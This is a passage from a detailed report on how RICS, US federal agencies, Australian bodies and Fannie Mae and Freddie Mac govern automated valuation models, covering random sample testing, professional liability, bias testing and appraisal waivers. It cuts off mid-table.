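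The decision must come from "an appropriately qualified and named surveyor who accepts responsibility for its use", or from someone working under that surveyor's supervision. RICS added this requirement after the consultation and modelled it on the sign-off in the Red Book. The working group reasoned that surveyors who must sign are more likely to inform themselves and take part in the process. The surveyor is responsible for how the output is used, whoever built the model. A surveyor who let a lender use the 300,000 figure for a loan of 270,000, despite the brochure, would have to defend that choice.

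Sawhney, Storey and Bagust, who work for RICS, argue that none of this is new work, since surveyors have always had to judge the material they rely on. That holds for a surveyor who reads one AI-generated lease summary, but the work would be new to a firm that has been sending out thousands of AVM figures without anyone looking at them.

### The exception for automated and high-volume outputs

Such a firm will probably rely on the exception at the end of section 4.2. RICS accepts that when a firm automates outputs or produces them in high volume, it is "generally neither necessary nor proportionate" to scrutinise every one and write a decision about it. But firms "remain accountable for each output", so they must take randomised dip samples at regular intervals to scrutinise the outputs and assure their quality.

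RICS does not say how many outputs make a high volume, and automation alone is enough to trigger the exception. A two-person practice that automates thirty AVM figures a month could therefore try to claim it. The word "generally" makes that claim difficult, because reading thirty figures is hardly disproportionate.

The sample has to be random, so a firm cannot satisfy the rule by examining only the figures that clients have queried, or only the easy ones. Beyond that, RICS leaves almost everything to the firm:

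- how many outputs to examine, and how often
- whether to compare them with sale prices, fresh valuations or something else
- how many bad figures are too many
- what to do about the outputs outside the sample when the sample goes badly
- whether to check before or after the client receives the figures

One argument for leaving the sample size open is that the same three sentences have to cover AVM figures, lease summaries and photographs of cracked walls, and no single size would suit them all. RICS also describes its standards as principles-based. But a firm that samples thoroughly has higher costs than a competitor that glances at a handful of figures, and both can tell clients they follow the standard. One respondent asked whether the provisions on reliance and assurance were adequate for the potential scale of the task. RICS says the working group discussed the comment, but it gives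 no specific answer in its published reasons.

It is also unclear who must be named. The duty to name a surveyor applies to the written decision about a given output, so if the exception removes the need for that decision, no surveyor has to be named. Sawhney and colleagues quote the rule that firms stay accountable for each output and then conclude that "the surveyor remains accountable", but the rule refers only to firms. A firm's policy on responsible AI use must set out the roles, responsibilities and liabilities of everyone involved in buying or using AI. The firm could use that policy to name one surveyor for the AVM as a whole, and would be wise to do so, but RICS does not clearly require it.

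### A firm with 20,000 figures a month

Suppose a regulated firm licenses an AVM that uses machine learning and sends lenders 20,000 figures a month, some for remortgages and some for updating the values of homes that already secure loans. Its main records on reliability might look like this:

| Record | Content for this AVM | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Material impact | The figures go straight to lenders, so the impact is material. | Once |
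| Choice of tool | Why the firm uses an AVM instead of desktop valuations, how often it is likely to be wrong, and what happens then | Before first use |
| Register of systems | The AVM, its two purposes, first used in April, next review in October | Kept up to date |
| Due diligence | The vendor's written answers, and the results of the firm's own test on 2,000 past sales | Before purchase |
| Risk register | "May overvalue new-build flats", rated amber | At least quarterly |
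| Responsible-use policy | The sampling plan, and the name of the surveyor who runs it | Reviewed periodically |

The test on past sales, the name in the policy and the details of the sampling plan go beyond what RICS expressly demands.

The head of residential valuation, a chartered surveyor, signs a written decision about the model as a whole. The decision follows the five headings, and its conclusion is that lenders can reasonably use the model's figures for ordinary houses and flats up to a stated loan-to-value ratio. Each month a computer picks 200 of the 20,000 figures at random, and a surveyor examines them.

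If a desktop check takes half an hour, checking all 20,000 figures would take 10,000 hours a month, enough to occupy about 67 surveyors working 150 hours each. Checking only the sample takes 100 hours, which one surveyor can do.

Under the exception, the firm does not have to scrutinise every output, but it does scrutinise these 200, so the ordinary rule seems to apply to them and each should get its own short written decision. Suppose the surveyor finds that 188 are usable and 12 are not, and that seven of the 12 are for new-build flats. The firm must then write to the lenders about those 12 properties.

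Twelve out of 200 is 6%, which suggests about 1,200 bad figures in the whole month, though the true number could be well above or below that. The firm is accountable for the other 1,188 or so that the sample did not find, but does not know which ones they are. A careful firm would stop issuing figures for new-build flats, recheck all those it issued that month, warn its lenders about the pattern and change the risk rating from amber to red.

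RICS does not spell out any of those steps. A careless firm could file the results, send 12 letters and draw another 200 next month. RICS could reasonably argue that a firm which ignores its own findings is not assuring quality, or that it is not carrying out its plan for managing the risk, but a disciplinary panel would have to infer the rule from general wording. The panel would face the same difficulty with a firm that examined 20 figures once a year, because that is also a random sample taken at a regular interval.

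Even the careful firm's desktop checks would miss a rotten roof. The firm could send someone to inspect a few of the 200 houses, but each inspection would cost much more than a desktop check.

### What the lender is buying

In this example the lender buys 19,800 statistical estimates that no surveyor has examined, from a firm that has promised to oversee the process. Under the Red Book's judgement rule, these are not written valuations. They aren't advice either, if Sawhney and colleagues are right that an output becomes advice through a surveyor's judgement.

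The two RICS standards can both apply without contradiction. The AI standard regulates a firm's conduct whatever it sells, while the Red Book determines what the firm may present as a valuation. The high-volume exception lifts a duty to put decisions in writing but does not change the status of the figures, so a firm can use it and still comply with the Red Book as long as it does not present the figures as valuations.

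The labels matter most when the figures reach someone who did not order them. A lender that ordered automated estimates knows that they are automated, but an investor who later buys the loans may see the name of an RICS-regulated firm next to a value of 300,000 and assume that a valuer considered the house. RICS requires the firm to tell its client in advance, in writing, when and for what purpose it will use AI, but does not require it to mark figures that nobody reviewed.

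Sampling may also change the status of the figures that are checked. A surveyor who examines one of the 200 figures and finds it sound has applied professional judgement to it. If the firm then sends that figure to the lender, the Red Book seems to make it a written valuation, for which the firm needs proper terms, a signed report and a responsible valuer. An unchecked figure in the same file would still be only a model output, a difference that RICS is unlikely to have intended.

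Firms can avoid the problem by sampling only after they have released the figures and treating the sample as a test of the model. This is simpler for the firm but worse for the lender, which may already have made the loan by the time someone finds an error.

### Whether lending is too risky for the exception

By contrast, RICS advises that AVMs should play only a supporting role in high-risk valuations, including those for lending. Yet the case study that gives this advice also reports, without criticism, that mortgage lenders commonly use AVMs for remortgages and low-risk loans, where the results often fall within an acceptable margin of error.

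The high-volume exception does not exclude high-risk work. The working group told respondents that the standard is "all aimed at high risk", since AI is high risk wherever it has a material impact on a surveyor's services. On that view, every output under the standard is high risk, including the thousands that nobody has to look at.

The case study carries less weight than the standard because RICS published it as supporting material, and it uses "should" where the standard uses "must". A firm that relied on the exception for mortgage lending would therefore not automatically be in breach. But under the exception, individual scrutiny is only *generally* unnecessary, and RICS's advice is a good reason to think that some loans fall outside that general rule.

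The sensible way to reconcile the two is to sort the figures before sampling them. Our firm might send a figure to a valuer whenever the loan exceeds 80% of the estimate or the FSD is above a set limit. If 3,000 of the 20,000 figures meet either criterion, the desktop checks take 1,500 hours a month, which is the work of ten surveyors. The firm would then sample from the remaining 17,000. Sampling is easiest to defend for homes that already secure a bank's loans, because the bank mainly needs the total to be right and no new loan depends on any one figure.

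### Accepting responsibility in English law

RICS can discipline a firm that breaks the standard, but it cannot order the firm to compensate a lender in the way a court can. A lender that sues in England usually relies on its contract and on the law of negligence. It normally has to show that the valuer fell short of what a reasonably competent valuer would have done, and that this caused a loss.

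Competent valuers disagree, so English judges allow a margin around the correct value, which they settle with the help of expert witnesses. In *Singer & Friedlander v John D Wood* (1977), the judge put the margin at 10% either way, or 15% in exceptional cases. In *K/S Lincoln v CB Richard Ellis Hotels* (2010), the judge suggested 5% for a standard house, 10% for a one-off property and 15% for a property with exceptional features. A valuer whose figure is inside the margin will normally win, even after careless work. If the figure is outside the margin, the court then considers whether the valuer was careless.

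If a court found that the terraced house was worth 280,000, a 5% margin would run from 266,000 to 294,000. The hedonic model's 300,000 would be outside that range, and the comparables model's 291,000 would be inside it.

No English court appears to have applied these margins to an AVM in a reported case, and doing so would be difficult. If the FSD is 10% and the errors follow a bell curve, about 62% of a model's estimates will be more than 5% away from the sale price. Sale prices are an imprecise measure of true market value, so somewhat fewer estimates would be more than 5% from that value. A firm that issues 20,000 figures a month would still miss the margin thousands of times, in both directions, even if its model worked as the vendor described.

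A court could allow a wider margin for a product that the lender knew to be an unreviewed estimate. It might do better to set the margin aside, because the margin reflects how far competent valuers differ and no valuer formed a view of the house. The court would then ask whether the firm took reasonable care in choosing and testing the model and in sampling its valuations.

The AI standard would be important evidence on that question. In *A new era for surveyors*, Cusack and Everett (2025), two partners at the law firm RPC, agree with RICS that the standard will count in legal proceedings. The firm could point out that its own professional body considers it generally unnecessary to scrutinise every output. The lender could demand the sampling records and ask why the firm went on valuing new-build flats after seven of them failed.

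The statement that firms "remain accountable for each output" would not make the firm pay for every wrong figure, because it is a professional rule and the lender would still have to prove carelessness or a broken promise. Even then, a valuer who gives a lender a careless figure is generally liable only for the part of the loss that comes from the figure being wrong, under the 1996 House of Lords decision in *South Australia Asset Management Corporation v York Montague*. If the house was worth 280,000 and the firm said 300,000, the lender can recover at most 20,000, even if it loses 50,000 because the market fell.

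Courts have recently seen many professionals who did not check what AI gave them. Sawhney and colleagues cite a public database with more than 1,300 such cases worldwide by early 2026, typically involving AI-generated material submitted to a court, often with invented citations. Those cases are a poor guide to AVMs, because an invented citation is plainly wrong as soon as anyone looks it up, whereas an estimate that is 8% too high may be an ordinary error of a good model.

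The named surveyor may also be personally liable. In *Merrett v Babb* (2001), an employed surveyor had signed a mortgage valuation for a firm that later became insolvent and left no insurance in place. The Court of Appeal held him personally liable to the buyer, who had relied on his valuation. A surveyor who signs a decision about a whole model is in a different position, because nobody relies on their opinion of a particular house. It would still be prudent to check whether the firm's insurance covers its staff, and for how long.

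RICS requires the firms it regulates to hold adequate professional indemnity insurance, which pays claims of this kind. It removed a separate insurance clause from the AI standard because its conduct rules already covered insurance. The working group noted that, for insurance purposes, a qualified surveyor is already responsible for reports that others have drafted. The new standard also requires firms to state in their client terms how far the insurance covers their use of AI, "if available", which allows for firms whose insurers have not yet given a clear answer.

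A mistake in an AVM can affect thousands of valuations in the same month, rather than the one house a valuer gets wrong by misreading a floor plan. This creates an insurance problem that ordinary valuations rarely do, because policies often treat claims with a common cause as one claim, with one limit. If a coding error overvalued 200 homes by 20,000 each and the owners later defaulted, lenders could claim up to 4 million from a firm whose policy paid no more than 1 million. The firm could try to recover the rest from the vendor, so it has good reason to read the vendor's answer about its liability before signing.

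### The missing RICS guidance and the Australian draft

At a meeting on 29 June 2026, members of RICS's valuation panel called for practical guidance on governance, transparency, data quality and professional liability, according to RICS's *PGP Report* (2026).

RICS announced a document, *Artificial intelligence in real estate valuation*, that could expand on the standard's three sentences about sampling. RICS planned to consult the public in the second quarter of 2026 and publish later in the year. As of early December, there is no sign of a consultation draft or a final text, so RICS has yet to add anything to those three sentences.

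The announced contents are how valuers currently use AI, the opportunities and risks, and how to verify information from AI tools. Sampling is not listed, though it could come up under verification. Christopher de Gruben, one of the two authors, co-chaired the working group for the AI standard. The other, Onur Demirci, founded a valuation firm that used AI but left the final conclusions solely to RICS-qualified valuers, so it did not need the exception.

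RICS could also use the next Red Book, due in 2028, to say what a client receives when nobody has reviewed the figure. RICS's *Response to IVSC consultation* (2026) confirms that work on that edition will follow the final version of the new international standards.

Australian valuers are at an earlier stage. By late 2026 their professional body, the Australian Property Institute, had released a draft protocol, *The Responsible Use of AI in Valuation Services*, which it links to in a notice to members, *IVS Exposure Draft released* (2026). On its *Exposure Drafts* page, the institute warns that such documents have no formal standing until it adopts them, and that members must not rely on or use them.

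For now, the more important text is a quality control protocol that has applied since 31 December 2025. The Australian Property Institute's *How to Establish VPCQ* (2025) defines the valuation process as including a physical inspection by the primary valuer, which it calls a prerequisite for a valuation. RICS is more permissive and lets a chartered surveyor turn a model's figure into a written valuation without inspecting the property.

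Under the Australian definition, none of the 20,000 figures in the example would be a valuation, not even the 200 that a surveyor checked at a desk. The Institute has separate rules for what it calls a "Residential Desktop Assessment" rather than a valuation. Even if its final AI protocol allowed checking by sample, the figures covered would not be valuations unless the Institute also changed its definition.

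Accountants in Australia also value assets, and their ethics board is working on its own guidance. In August, APESB (2026) prepared a preliminary draft meant to reinforce the ethical duties accountants already have when they use AI in valuation or forensic work.

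## The United States rule of 2025: lenders must test automated valuations by random sample

RICS wants a named surveyor to take responsibility for an automated valuation. American mortgage law puts the duty on the lender when no appraiser has taken responsibility for the value. Since 1 October 2025, a lender that uses an AVM to decide on a home loan has had to keep policies and controls for the model, including a requirement for random sample testing. The lender doesn't have to have each valuation reviewed or name a person responsible for the model.

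The rule began with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, in which Congress told six federal agencies to set quality-control standards for automated valuation models (AVMs) in mortgage lending. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve Board and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervise banks. The others are the credit union regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which oversees the mortgage buyers Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The agencies proposed a rule in 2023 and published the final text, with their reasons, in the Federal Register as *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024).

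### Which decisions the rule covers

The rule applies to mortgage originators, meaning anyone paid to take a mortgage application, help a consumer get a mortgage, or offer or negotiate its terms. It also applies to firms that bundle mortgages into securities. The agencies included these firms partly because of the 2008 financial crisis, when lenders who could resell a mortgage had little reason to care about its quality.

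The rule covers a home only if it is the borrower's main residence and has no more than four units. Flats and mobile homes count, but holiday houses do not. *Mortgage Originators and Secondary Market Participants Take Note* (2025), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, says the rule also covers business loans, so it protects a baker who borrows against her house to buy ovens.

Whether the rule applies to a given estimate depends on what the institution does with it:

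| Use of the AVM | Does the rule apply? | Who answers for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding on a new mortgage without an appraisal | Yes | The lender |
| Changing the terms of an existing mortgage | Yes | The lender |
| Preparing an "evaluation", a less formal substitute for an appraisal | Yes | The lender |
| Deciding whether to waive an appraisal | Yes | The mortgage buyer that offers the waiver |
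| Preparing an appraisal, by a licensed or certified appraiser | No | The appraiser |
| Reviewing a finished appraisal or evaluation | No | Whoever made the original valuation |
| Monitoring the homes behind existing loans | No | The lender, under general bank supervision |

The agencies excluded appraisers from the rule because USPAP, the American appraisal standards, already makes them responsible for a credible result. In the agencies' view, an appraiser's conclusion must be supportable independently of any AVM, and lenders could hardly control the software used by all the independent appraisers they work with. Most commenters agreed, but a few objected that appraisers could then use untested models. If an appraiser simply copied a model's estimate into a report, the rule would not cover that figure, but the appraiser would be violating USPAP.

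Banks may use evaluations in place of appraisals for certain loans. The person who prepares an evaluation needs no appraiser's licence and does not have to follow USPAP. The rule covers models used in evaluations, even though a person may well be involved in the valuation. The duty therefore falls on the institution wherever no licensed appraiser is responsible for the value.

The rule does not cover monitoring, so a bank can run an AVM over 5,000 homes that secure its credit lines without meeting the standards. If it then uses 40 of those estimates to cut the borrowers' credit limits, it is making credit decisions, and the rule applies to the model for that purpose. A cautious bank will test the model before the first run, since it can't know in advance which estimates it will act on.

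### The five standards

The institution must adopt policies, practices, procedures and control systems to ensure that its AVMs meet quality-control standards designed to do five things. The agencies do not prescribe how institutions must do this, so the examples below are illustrations.

1. Ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates. The FDIC's example is back-testing, which means comparing a model's past estimates with the prices at which the homes sold.
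2. Protect against the manipulation of data. A lender might stop loan officers from changing the floor area and running the model again, or at least keep a record of every run.
3. Seek to avoid conflicts of interest. The person who chooses the model should not earn a commission on the loan. The draft said "avoid", until two commenters pointed out that Congress had written "seek to avoid", which asks for an effort and does not guarantee a result.
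4. Require random sample testing and reviews.
5. Comply with applicable nondiscrimination laws. Congress did not list this one, but it had let the agencies add other factors they thought appropriate.

The agencies say little about random sample testing. They do not define the group to be sampled, which could be all the model's estimates, the lender's own loans or recent sales in its area. Nor do they give a sample size, a frequency, a benchmark or a pass mark. They come closest to describing what a test should involve when they say that fair lending reviews could support the random testing.

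The random-sample requirement is much like the RICS provision on dip samples. But RICS asks firms to look at the outputs they have issued, while an American lender could probably comply by testing the model on homes it has never lent against.

### Why there are no numerical requirements

About 50 organisations and individuals commented on the draft, and most liked its flexibility. They argued that a detailed rule would soon be out of date because modelling techniques change quickly, and that a small credit union and a national bank need different controls.

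A minority of commenters wanted the rule to require more. One asked for fixed standards on testing, validation and the confidence needed for a particular transaction. Another wanted standardised confidence scores and report formats, a request the common MISMO score has since partly met. One argued that community banks might prefer clear, simple instructions to flexibility, and another argued that borrowers deserve the same protection from a small lender as from a large one. Several called for an independent non-profit body to test AVMs for accuracy and racial bias.

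The agencies kept the flexible version. They said detailed rules would be hard to write for such complex models and varied lenders, and could "become unmanageable over time" as technology changed. They also pointed to their existing guidance on appraisals, model risk and outside suppliers. Lenders may choose to use independent testers.

Changing technology is a good reason not to prescribe a statistical method, but a weaker reason to omit a few basic requirements, such as withholding the benchmark prices from the model, recording the sample size and setting a tolerance before seeing the results. Those requirements would suit a hedonic equation and a neural network equally well.

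In its cost estimates, the FDIC assumed that a small bank would spend 120 hours on compliance in the first year and 40 in each later year, including five on record-keeping. The other 35 hours have to cover all five standards. That is plenty of time to compare a file of estimates with recorded sale prices, but if the bank spent all of it on desktop checks at half an hour each, it could check only 70 homes a year.

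The FDIC also searched nearly 22,000 of its bank examination reports from 2011 to 2021 for past problems and found 44, or 0.2%, that criticised a bank's handling of AVMs. This low share is weak evidence that banks handled AVMs well, because the FDIC's experts believed that at most about 10% of its banks used them for the decisions the rule covers. If a tenth of the reports were about such banks, the 44 would be about 2% of those reports. Examiners may also not have looked closely at AVMs before there was a rule.

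### When a vendor supplies the model

Most small lenders buy their estimates from vendors, and several commenters thought the vendors should bear the duty. They said small lenders can't see the data or the algorithm and lack the bargaining power to demand them. One commenter proposed a safe harbour for small lenders, and another proposed that a third party's certificate be sufficient proof of compliance.

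The agencies refused because Congress had placed the duty on originators and issuers and had provided no exemptions. A lender that uses an outside model remains responsible for ensuring that the vendor complies with the law. Only lenders that get an appraisal waiver from Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac are relieved of the duty, because the company buying the mortgage uses the AVM in that case.

A lender may rely on the vendor's testing instead of running the tests itself if it has suitable procedures for judging whether that testing is sufficient, but it should not rely solely on what the vendor says about its own results. For example, if a vendor reports that 85% of its estimates are within 10% of the sale price, a credit union should at least ask which homes the vendor used, when it produced the estimates and how many homes it declined to value. The credit union should then check whether the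 answers fit the homes it lends on.

One commenter said that testing is cheap and easy for lenders of every size, while others said that small institutions couldn't manage it. To some extent they were talking about different tests. Checking accuracy requires only a list of estimates and a list of sale prices, and a lender can buy both without knowing how the model works. Checking for discrimination requires data on many more loans and some statistical expertise.

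### Testing against later sales

Testers usually keep an accuracy test blind by comparing estimates with later sales, since many models take in new sale prices as soon as the records appear.

Even an estimate made before the sale may draw on the asking price, and often on the listing's photographs and corrected floor area. Nearly all recently sold homes had a listing, so a test on them overstates the accuracy of a model that a lender will use for refinancings, where there is usually no current listing. At least one commenter asked the agencies for guidance on whether AVMs should use pricing information, but the agencies issued none.

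A tester can deal with this by collecting estimates for a large number of homes at regular intervals, storing them, and waiting to see which homes sell. For each sale, the tester goes back to the last estimate made before the house was listed. Here are ten invented sales, with the model's estimates from before and after the listing:

| House | Sale price | Estimate before listing | Error | Estimate after listing | Error |
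|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $260,000 | $273,000 | +5% | $262,600 | +1% |
| 2 | $250,000 | $230,000 | −8% | $245,000 | −2% |
| 3 | $400,000 | $412,000 | +3% | $404,000 | +1% |
| 4 | $200,000 | $236,000 | +18% | $206,000 | +3% |
| 5 | $350,000 | $343,000 | −2% | $346,500 | −1% |
| 6 | $500,000 | $440,000 | −12% | $490,000 | −2% |
| 7 | $150,000 | $186,000 | +24% | $156,000 | +4% |
| 8 | $320,000 | $336,000 | +5% | $320,000 | 0% |
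| 9 | $600,000 | $558,000 | −7% | $594,000 | −1% |
| 10 | $300,000 | $327,000 | +9% | $306,000 | +2% |

Estimates made after the listing have a median absolute error of 1.5%, and every one is within 10% of the price. Estimates made before it have a median absolute error of 7.5%, only seven of the ten are within 10%, and they are on average 3.5% too high. Zillow reports a gap of about the same size between homes on and off the market. Both results are correct, but a lender that refinances homes should use the earlier estimates.

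If the owner of House 7 had refinanced before the listing, a lender willing to advance 80% of the model's figure would have lent $148,800 on a house that sold for $150,000. The lender could not have seen this risk from the median.

A smaller problem with stored estimates is that prices can change before the sale. If the model valued a house in March and local prices rose 2% before the sale closed in June, a perfect March estimate will look about 2% too low. The tester can correct for this with a local price index.

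Even with better timing, the test covers only houses that have sold. Owners may repaint and repair before selling, so these houses may be in better condition than those being refinanced. To test the model on refinancings, a lender would have to pay for appraisals of a random sample of its own, which cost far more than public sale records. A sensible programme would probably combine a large test on sales with a small number of these appraisals.

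### Choosing among several models

Many lenders subscribe to more than one AVM and arrange them in what the industry calls a cascade. The lender ranks the models, often by area or type of home, and tries the highest-ranked one first. If that model returns no value, or its confidence score is too low, the request goes to the next model. If every model fails, the request goes to a person.

A model's hit rate, the share of requests for which it returns a value, complicates the testing. For example, a lender might send 1,000 requests to model A, which values 800 homes. Model B values 150 of the remaining 200, and appraisers value the last 50. B may have an excellent record across the whole county, but here it is used only for homes that A did not value, which are likely to be unusual or poorly documented. The lender should therefore test B on homes of that kind, because its average accuracy across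 all homes will overstate its accuracy on these.

The lender also has to decide in advance the order in which it will use its models. A loan officer who can see three estimates and use any of them has a reason to pick the highest. Suppose the three models are unbiased, their errors are independent and normally distributed, and each has a forecast standard deviation of 10%. The highest estimate will then be about 8.5% too high on average. Real models share much of their data and tend to make similar mistakes, so the effect would normally be smaller, but it would still push loans upwards. Testing each model separately would not reveal this effect, so the lender has to test the figure it actually used. Its protections against manipulation and conflicts of interest matter here as much as its accuracy statistics.

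### The dispute over the nondiscrimination standard

Commenters disagreed most about the nondiscrimination standard. Supporters argued that AVMs learn from past prices and may reproduce the prejudices those prices reflect. Opponents replied that fair lending laws already applied, that documented cases of bias in AVMs were rare, and that a model with no data on the owner's race may be fairer than an appraiser who meets the family.

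The agencies accepted part of both arguments. They wrote that AVMs involve less human discretion and could reduce bias, but that a biased model could do widespread harm because it values so many homes. They added the standard to make lenders more aware of the existing laws and to create a separate duty to have policies for complying with them.

The CFPB admitted that a lender with few automated valuations may be unable to detect discrimination. For example, a lender might have 170 test sales in mostly white neighbourhoods, where 68% of estimates are within 10% of the price, and 30 in mostly Black neighbourhoods, where 58% are. With so few sales, chance alone would often produce a gap of that size. The CFPB suggested that small lenders could instead choose vendors that test for discrimination, and could control how employees decide when to use a model or whether to accept its figure.

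### Are the errors larger in majority-Black neighbourhoods?

The best-known research on this question comes from the Urban Institute, a Washington think tank. *How Automated Valuation Models Can Disproportionately Affect Majority-Black Neighborhoods* (Neal, Strochak and colleagues, 2020) compared automated estimates with sale prices and found larger errors, as a percentage of the price, in majority-Black neighbourhoods than in majority-white ones. A 2022 follow-up took the condition of the homes into account and still found a gap. Models have changed a good deal since then, so these studies are a reason to test current models but don't show how those models would perform.

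The study measured errors in percentages, so the same dollar error counts for more on a cheaper house. An error of $20,000 is 13% of a $150,000 house but only 5% of a $400,000 one. Homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods sell for less on average, so part of the gap may reflect lower prices. Older housing, fewer sales and patchy records could also widen the errors, even if the model doesn't use race. Knowing these causes helps a vendor improve the model but doesn't help an owner whose house it has misvalued.

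A model can be right on average in two neighbourhoods and still affect their residents differently if its errors are larger in one of them. If errors follow a bell curve and the forecast standard deviation is 10% in the first neighbourhood and 15% in the second, about 16% of homes in the first and 25% in the second get an estimate more than 10% too low. More owners in the second neighbourhood will be refused refinancing, or will have to wait and pay for an appraisal, while others will be able to borrow more than their homes can support.

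A harder objection to testing against sale prices is that discrimination may have kept prices down in a neighbourhood. A model that predicts those prices perfectly will then have no error. Some would call that model accurate, because a lender that has to sell the house will get only the depressed price. Others would say it helps keep the price depressed. Testing more sales cannot settle this, because the two sides disagree about whether the sale price is the right benchmark.

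The law has meanwhile moved away from the kind of evidence these studies provide. The standard requires compliance with "applicable" nondiscrimination laws, so it weakens when those laws do. One of them is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which the CFPB implements through Regulation B. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that the CFPB removed the "effects test" from that regulation, effective 21 July 2026. Under this test, also called disparate impact, a lender could be liable for a neutral practice that harmed a protected group more than others, even if nobody intended it. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in fair lending supervision and enforcement, and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

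An AVM that never receives data on race will rarely provide direct evidence of intent to discriminate, so in practice this change removes much of the standard's force under that Act. But Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) warns that courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the Act. The Fair Housing Act also bans discrimination in home lending and appraisal, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows disparate impact claims. A lender that stops comparing errors across neighbourhoods would therefore take a legal risk and might also learn less about its model.

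### The rule in 2026

The AVM rule appears to be unchanged. The FHFA's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024) page still listed it without amendment in July 2026, and the CFPB's *Quality control standards for automated valuation models* page still had the first version of its guide for small lenders in June. No court challenge or enforcement case under the rule seems to have become public by early December. The federal agencies, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can enforce the rule against the institutions they oversee. It has no penalties of its own, so fines and other sanctions come from the laws those bodies already apply, as Mayer Brown notes.

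The guidance around the rule has changed more. When the agencies declined to set numerical requirements, they pointed to bank regulators' detailed 2011 guidance on model risk. The three banking regulators replaced that guidance in April 2026. The new text still discusses testing, validation and vendors' models, but OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing it, states that the new guidance contains no enforceable standards and that examiners will not criticise a bank for departing from it. The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

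A bank must still obey the AVM rule, including its requirement for random testing. But an examiner who thinks 20 test sales a year are too few now has less to cite. The separate appraisal guidelines of 2010 still include advice on validating AVMs, though they too are guidance.

The White House is pressing for more use of automated valuations. According to its *Fact Sheet* (2026), an executive order of March 2026 directs banking regulators to modernise the appraisal rules, for example by expanding alternative valuation models. But the order's text only tells agencies to "consider" such changes, as quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Executive order seeks to promote mortgage lending by community and smaller banks* (2026). The order does not itself revise any regulation, according to Cooley's *Executive Order Seeks to Expand Access to Mortgage Credit*.

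ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations give recommendations for improving home appraisal regulations* (2026) summarises how three banking and housing finance groups responded in August. The groups want regulators to align the appraisal guidelines with the new model risk guidance, and to let banks use automated tools for the primary review of a property without asking permission. They also want to raise the value below which a home loan needs no appraisal from $400,000 to $625,000. That increase would let banks use an evaluation in place of an appraisal for many more loans, and lenders would have to answer for many more values that no licensed appraiser had signed.

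## Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac: loans accepted without an appraisal

American lenders sell many of their mortgages to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which bundle them into securities and guarantee the payments to investors. Fannie Mae owns or guarantees about 24% of the country's single-family mortgages. It requires an appraisal for most loans, but both companies let lenders skip it on certain lower-risk loans. Fannie Mae calls this "value acceptance" and Freddie Mac calls it "automated collateral evaluation" (ACE). The older name, "appraisal waiver", covers both.

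With a waiver, no appraiser gives an opinion of the home's value, and nobody has to examine the figure for that home before the lender makes the loan. The lender isn't responsible for the figure's accuracy either, so most of the risk that it is wrong passes to the company that buys the loan.

### How a lender gets a waiver

Suppose a homeowner owes $200,000, wants to refinance, and thinks her house is worth $300,000. Fannie Mae's *Single-Family Credit Risk Management* (2026), a presentation for investors, and the company's selling guide describe a process that runs like this:

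1. The lender enters the loan into Fannie Mae's automated underwriting system, along with a value for the house. For a refinancing, this is the lender's or the borrower's own estimate. For a purchase, it must be the price in the sales contract.
2. The system checks whether the type of loan, the type of property and the loan-to-value ratio qualify.
3. The system looks for an earlier appraisal of the same house among the roughly 80 million in Fannie Mae's database. If the software flagged that appraisal as too high, the lender gets no waiver.
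4. A valuation model tests the submitted $300,000. If the model reasonably supports it, the system offers a waiver.
5. The lender accepts the offer or orders an appraisal.

Freddie Mac's process is similar. When it introduced appraisal waivers for home purchases, Freddie Mac (2017) described models that use estate agents' listings, public records and its own history of home values.

Fannie Mae uses the model to check the owner's estimate of the home's value, and if the estimate passes, the loan is based on it. For example, if the owner estimates $300,000 and the model estimates $290,000, and Fannie Mae considers that close enough, it accepts the loan with a value of $300,000. The selling guide does not say how close the two figures must be. If a 10% difference were allowed, the owner of a house that the model values at $300,000 could claim $330,000, and a loan of $264,000 would then count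 as 80% of the home's value instead of 88%. Owners have more reason to estimate high than low, so the accepted values could be too high on average even if the model is unbiased. Purchases don't have this problem, because the contract sets the figure.

### Which loans qualify

Fannie Mae's *Value Acceptance* (2026), a chapter of its selling guide, limits appraisal waivers to single-unit houses and flats with a price or estimated value below $1 million. The home may be a main residence or a second home. An investment property qualifies only if the loan is a refinancing. The exclusions include manufactured homes, homes not yet built and homes with resale restrictions.

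The lender must still order an appraisal if the law requires one or if the lender knows something about the house that makes one advisable. Freddie Mac is a little more lenient about known defects. A lender can accept its waiver despite minor ones, such as a cracked window or missing trim, but an active roof leak does not count as minor, according to Pennymac's *Freddie Mac Bulletin 2025-1* (2025).

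In early 2025, both companies raised the loan-to-value ceiling for waivers on purchases from 80% to 90%, a change their regulator, the FHFA, had announced the previous October. With a loan at the old limit, a home had to be worth 20% less than its price before the loan exceeded its value, and now 10% is enough. If the only evidence of value were a model with a forecast standard deviation of 10%, the chance of a loan at the limit exceeding the home's value would rise from about one in fifty to one in six. The real chance should be lower because the contract price is also evidence of value.

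The FHFA announced a higher ceiling of 97% for a variant in which somebody visits the home. This variant is mainly for houses with no usable earlier appraisal. Fannie Mae's *Value Acceptance + Property Data* (2025) requires a trained data collector to go through the house with a hand-held device, take photographs, draw a floor plan and report any structural or safety problems. The collector needs no appraiser's licence and gives no opinion of value. The lender must check the collector's background every year and make sure the collector has no ties to the deal.

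In this variant, a data collector inspects the house and the model values it, whereas an appraiser would do both. The collector has a fair chance of finding a rotten roof, but an ordinary waiver relies on an earlier appraisal that may predate the rot.

### How common waivers are

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, tracks the share of loans with waivers. The Appraisal Institute's *New Orleans Call for Proposals + State Legislative Update* (2026), a newsletter from an appraisers' professional body, gives its latest figures:

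| Share of loans with a waiver | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
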